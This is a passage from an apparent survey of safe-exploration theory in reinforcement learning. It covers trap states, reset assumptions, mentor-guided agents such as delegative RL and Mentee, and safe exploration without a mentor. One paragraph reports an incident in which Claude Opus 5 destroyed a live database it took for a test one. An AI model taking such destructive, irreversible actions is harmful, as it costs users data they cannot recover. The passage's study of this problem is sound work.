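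As a child, one of the three authors couldn't rule out that he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, accepting that he might be missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent can't accept the chance of missing out, so it would eventually have to jump.

The result is less sweeping than the paper's title suggests, because destruction may lie arbitrarily far in the future and "incapacitated" is a technical term. Cohen and colleagues concede that the term would be an odd description of a chess program that cannot destroy itself, though they think it fits a person or an autopilot.

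The theorem does not apply to an agent that gives up asymptotic optimality. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward given prior beliefs about all computable environments, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring once the risk no longer seems worthwhile. In the two-state choice, such an agent might believe that b leads to a reward of 1 forever with probability q and to the trap otherwise. It would compare 10q with 9 and take b only if q were above 0.9. Its safety then depends on its prior beliefs, and if b did lead to the better state, an agent with q at or below 0.9 would never find out.

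### Lower benchmarks, resets and simulation

Brafman and Tennenholtz defended the benchmark by arguing that no higher one is attainable. This is correct for an agent that starts with no knowledge and gets no help, but the highest attainable benchmark can still be worth little. Under this one, an agent that has entered Hell counts as successful, as Plaut and colleagues note. The impossibility argument also depends entirely on the agent's ignorance, so a reliable warning about b would defeat it. Kosoy argues that such knowledge usually exists, at least for tasks people can already do, and that the challenge is to transfer it to the algorithm.

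Many theorists avoid the problem by assuming a reset after each episode, so a fall loses the agent only the rest of that episode. The agent may still need many falls to learn. By the theory's figure, an R-max agent returned to state 1 after every fall would take b about two million times before b became known. That is acceptable in a video game, but Kosoy objects that it is not when the agent controls a spaceship or performs surgery. Even in a robotics laboratory, a reset may mean that an operator has to replace worn parts or clear the workspace, which is why Dai proposes to treat resets as undesirable actions and count them.

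Some episodic results don't require a physical reset. Instead, they compare the agent's performance in each episode with the best it could do given what happened in earlier episodes. Kosoy points out that this comparison takes any earlier fall into a trap as given, so the agent can have low regret while still in the trap.

An agent can also make its fatal mistakes in simulation, where they do no damage. This helps to the extent that the simulator contains the same traps as the real world. *Concrete Problems* recommends learning about dangers in simulation, then exploring more conservatively in the real world, but expects that some real exploration will always be necessary because simulators cannot capture complex situations perfectly. Plaut and colleagues add that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet situations absent from its training.

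The agent also has to know which environment it is in. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data. Good work afterwards would not bring back the rest, so this is the kind of mistake the PAC-MDP theorems leave out. The incident is not evidence against the theorems, because agents of this kind have no PAC-MDP guarantee and the reported cause was a mix-up, not optimistic exploration.

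## Learners that ask for help or stay within what is known to be safe

An agent on its own can't tell the two-state environment with the trap from its copy with the actions swapped, but one demonstration from a mentor who knows which environment the agent is in is enough. With a mentor's help, an agent can have a guarantee that accounts for falls into traps, though the guarantee depends on assumptions about the mentor.

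### Delegative reinforcement learning

In what Kosoy calls delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can let a mentor choose the action at any step. The agent then sees the action and its result, and the run continues without resets.

The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, all equally likely. Each one describes both the environment and the mentor, including how likely the mentor is to take each action in each state. The mentor must never take an action that could lead into a trap, and in every state it must take some long-run optimal action with a probability above a fixed minimum p.

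The algorithm then works as follows:

1. The agent draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses still on its list. If there is one under which the mentor would never take this action in this state, the agent delegates.
3. After each step, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and strikes off any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

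The check in step 2 keeps the agent out of traps as long as the true hypothesis is on the list, because an action passes only if the real mentor sometimes takes it, and the real mentor never takes a fatal one. The probability that the agent ever removes the true hypothesis from the list is at most η(N−1).

Suppose the agent has two hypotheses about action b in state 1. Under the first, b leads to the trap and the mentor always chooses a. Under the second, b leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 forever, and the mentor chooses b one time in ten. Whenever the agent draws the second hypothesis, it would take b, but it delegates to the mentor because the first hypothesis has not been ruled out. If the mentor takes b, the first hypothesis must be false. If the mentor takes a, the odds of the second hypothesis are multiplied by 0.9, and with η = 0.01 the agent discards it after 44 such delegations.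 The agent therefore never takes b if it leads to the trap, and reaches the better state with a probability of 99% if b leads there.

The number of delegations is limited because each one is informative. The agent delegates when the hypotheses on its list disagree about whether the mentor would ever take some action, so the mentor's choice shifts the agent's beliefs by at least a certain amount on average. Since the agent starts with an uncertainty of ln N, the expected number of delegations is at most about ln N/(ηp).

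Kosoy bounds regret against the optimal policy, so the regret includes all the reward lost by falling into a trap. With regret scaled to a maximum of 1, the bound is of order (1−γ)^(1/4). With high probability, the number of delegations is at most of order (1−γ)^(−1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret falls to a tenth and the bound on delegations rises tenfold. The agent has to know γ in advance, because η and the number of steps per drawn hypothesis depend on it.

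These rates hide large factors. With ten hypotheses, four actions and p = 0.1, the regret bound becomes informative, by dropping below 1, only at a horizon of about 32 million steps. That figure leaves out a constant and assumes that recoverable mistakes add almost nothing to the regret.

The theorem's conditions allow the mentor to be a poor guide to reward, but not to make mistakes about traps. Suppose b leads to the trap and the mentor takes it by mistake once in a thousand times. A correct description of this mentor gives b a positive probability, so the check no longer blocks b, and the agent will take it as soon as it draws the other hypothesis.

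The list must also include the true hypothesis, and the agent has to update the probability of every hypothesis at every step. These updates are feasible for ten hypotheses, but a list that covered a realistic environment would be far too long. Plaut and colleagues object that such updates are intractable without strong assumptions.

### Asking when a state is unfamiliar

Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, since a real agent will probably never see exactly the same state twice. Their agent therefore can't ask about every state, as it eventually could if there were finitely many. It asks when the current state is too unlike those it has asked about before, and the mentor shows what it would do there. The agent keeps no list of hypotheses, never sees rewards, and learns only from these demonstrations.

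This requires knowledge to carry over between similar states, an assumption the paper calls local generalization. Each state is a point in n-dimensional space. If the agent is in state s and copies what the mentor would do in state s′, the result may differ from that of the mentor's own choice in s by at most

L × (distance between s and s′),

where L is a constant the agent doesn't need to know. The difference may be in the probability of a catastrophe or in the probabilities of the next states. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot will usually call for the same treatment.

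The proof builds the agent in three steps, which the paper calls reductions. The first starts with a standard learner that predicts the mentor's action in every state and always finds out afterwards whether it was right. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known and fairly simple class, and the states are sufficiently spread out, the learner's number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of T, the length of the run. Plaut and colleagues then let the learner ask the mentor on only about k randomly chosen time steps, which multiplies the bound on its mistakes by T/k.

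The second reduction adds a check for familiarity. Before the agent acts on a prediction, it looks for an earlier state within distance r where it asked for help and the mentor took the same action. If it finds none, it asks for help and copies the mentor. A wrong prediction can then do at most L × r damage, because the mentor took the same action in a nearby state. Plaut and colleagues set r to T^(−1/(n+1)) and k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring logarithmic factors, the agent then makes about T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes, which do about T^(−1/(2n+2)) damage in total. The total risk that the agent adds to the mentor's own therefore shrinks as the planned run gets longer, even though there are more steps on which something could go wrong.

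The third reduction turns this safety result into a result about reward. Regret here compares two runs from the same starting state, one by the mentor and one by the agent. An agent that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven therefore has a regret of nearly T. Since a departure from the mentor's path can reduce the reward by at most 1 on each later step, regret is at most T+1 times the total damage, or about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

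The number of queries grows at the same rate as the regret. Both grow more slowly than T, so the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrink towards zero. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for environments with traps and infinitely many states.

The rate depends heavily on the dimension n. The exponent is 3/4 in one dimension and 21/22 in ten. If we ignore constants and logarithms, an agent in one dimension asks for help on a tenth of its steps when T is 10,000. In ten dimensions, the share doesn't fall that low until T reaches 10²², and over a million steps the agent asks about half the time. Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite-state environments in which every mistake is recoverable, so traps are not the cause. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent some data at the start, so that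 it doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions.

They don't require a good mentor, but regret is measured against the mentor, so the guarantee is weak when the mentor is bad. If the mentor enters a trap half the time, an agent that does the same has no regret. Kosoy's agent can do far better than its mentor, but only if the mentor never enters a trap.

Similarity can also mislead the agent. If the risk of cancer jumps for spots above 3 mm, an agent that compares spots only by size will treat a 3.1 mm spot as familiar and won't ask for help. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description would place spots just below and just above 3 mm far apart, and that the agent only needs to recognise unfamiliar states, not construct the description. But their algorithm needs exact distances, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and they acknowledge that building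 one is a major open problem. Without the assumption about similarity, no algorithm can guarantee avoiding catastrophe, even when the mentor's policy comes from a simple class.

### Asking when there is something to learn

Mentee, an agent designed by Cohen and colleagues, considers every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate, and it needs no measure of similarity. It has beliefs about both the environment and the mentor's policy. At each step it works out how much these beliefs would change, on average, if the mentor took over for one step, two steps, and so on. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it can't keep learning a fixed amount forever, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. In the long run, its policy performs at least as well as the mentor's and may perform better.

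Like a PAC-MDP guarantee, this comparison starts from the agent's current position, so it leaves out the harm from any trap the agent has already fallen into. Cohen and colleagues concede that they can't guarantee the agent's overall safety. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor, but when it doesn't defer to the mentor, it does what it believes is best, and a bad generalization could lead it into a trap.

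They tested an approximate version on a ten-by-ten grid. Each square had a 20% chance of being a trap, which gave a reward of −30 on every later step. Reward dispensers, at least five moves from the start, gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee considered 15¹⁰⁰ possible mentor policies, which was manageable only because it could learn about each square separately.

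Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. So a mentor that knows where the traps are can be very useful even if it knows nothing about where the rewards are. The experiment didn't include a mentor that is sometimes wrong about the traps.

An agent can also ask for help after a mistake. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents PAINT, a method in which a robot learns to recognise when it is stuck, for example because it has pushed an object off the table, and calls a person to reset the scene. The person also labels some of the robot's past states as reversible or irreversible. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so a binary search can find the first irreversible state in a run of 100,000 steps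 with about 17 labels. On difficult object-handling tasks, the robot needed around 100 interventions in 3 million steps of training. The method helps only when a person can undo the mistake.

### Learning safely without a mentor

Without a mentor, an agent has to learn from actions that are safe under every hypothesis it still considers plausible. Sometimes these actions reveal too little. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, gives the example of a controller for a device that is either healthy or worn. A healthy device can run at full power forever. In a worn one, every command uses up part of a fixed thermal margin. The controller has only a noisy sensor to tell it which kind of device it is running.

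Commands that would be safe for a worn device can provide only a fixed total amount of evidence, however long the run. The evidence needed to justify full power grows with the logarithm of T, because Saligrama allows a smaller risk of failure in longer runs. In a long enough run, the controller can't safely gather enough evidence to run a healthy device at full power, and its regret grows in proportion to T. Regret can grow more slowly if the agent can repeat a safe and informative experiment. In Saligrama's braking example, braking as hard as possible is such an experiment, and regret grows only about as fast as √T.

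Liaw and Plaut replace the mentor with three pieces of prior knowledge: doing nothing is always safe, an existing policy works well in familiar situations, and the reward for using that policy changes no faster than a known rate L as situations become less familiar. In their earlier impossibility result, every situation was at distance T from the familiar ones. A cautious agent can succeed if situations instead come independently from one fixed distribution.

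In a run of T steps, the algorithm never acts in situations further away than about ln T. For a million steps that distance is about 14, so with L = 1 a single mistake loses at most about 14, which the agent can make up. The algorithm divides this region into small cells and acts in each one until the evidence shows that acting there does harm. Regret grows more slowly than T, although the rate again worsens with the dimension. The model has no trap states, because an action never affects which situations come later. A loss is irreparable only in the sense that it is too large to make up within a run of a given length.

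*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) presents CoLSAFE-MDP, a method for an agent that knows exactly where each action leads but not which states are safe. The agent is given a set of safe starting states and knows that safety changes by at most L per unit of distance. If L is 0.08 and the agent determines from its measurements that a state is at least 0.2 above the safety threshold, then every state within a distance of 2.5 must also be safe. The agent enters such a state only if it can get there and back through other states it has certified as safe. With probability at least 1−δ, it never enters an unsafe state.

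After a limited period of exploration, the agent's policy is also near-optimal among those that stay within the safe region. However, with the settings from the paper's experiments, the theorem allows a shortfall of more than 16 in total reward, where each reward is between 0 and 1 and the total can be at most 100.

In a simulation on a 40-by-40 grid of real Martian terrain, where about a sixth of the squares were too steep, CoLSAFE-MDP made no unsafe moves and an older method made one. Murali and colleagues also report that CoLSAFE-MDP certified 1,979 safe states, compared with 674 for the older method. The grid has only 1,600 squares, so 1,979 can't be a count of distinct squares. The claim that CoLSAFE-MDP found nearly three times as many safe states is therefore doubtful.

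*Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)* (Bossens and Bishop, 2021) extends E3 to problems where each action has a safety cost as well as a reward, and the expected discounted total of these costs must stay within a budget. E4 adds an escape plan to E3's reward and exploration plans, which takes the agent back to known states as quickly as possible. The agent switches to this plan if it risks exceeding its budget while trying actions in unknown states.

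The agent can't know exactly how to get back from a state it has hardly visited, so it plans for the worst case among all the transition probabilities it considers possible. Prior knowledge, rather than a mentor, has to limit that set. If the agent considered every transition possible, the worst case would be that no action ever leads back, and it could not plan an escape. Bossens and Bishop prove that, with a suitable set, E4 needs only a polynomial number of steps to find a near-optimal policy within the budget, and with high probability stays within the budget while learning.

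The proof for E4 assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps on average. E4 can therefore limit the harm an agent does while exploring a recoverable environment, but it has no guarantee in the two-state environment, where no action leads back from state 2.
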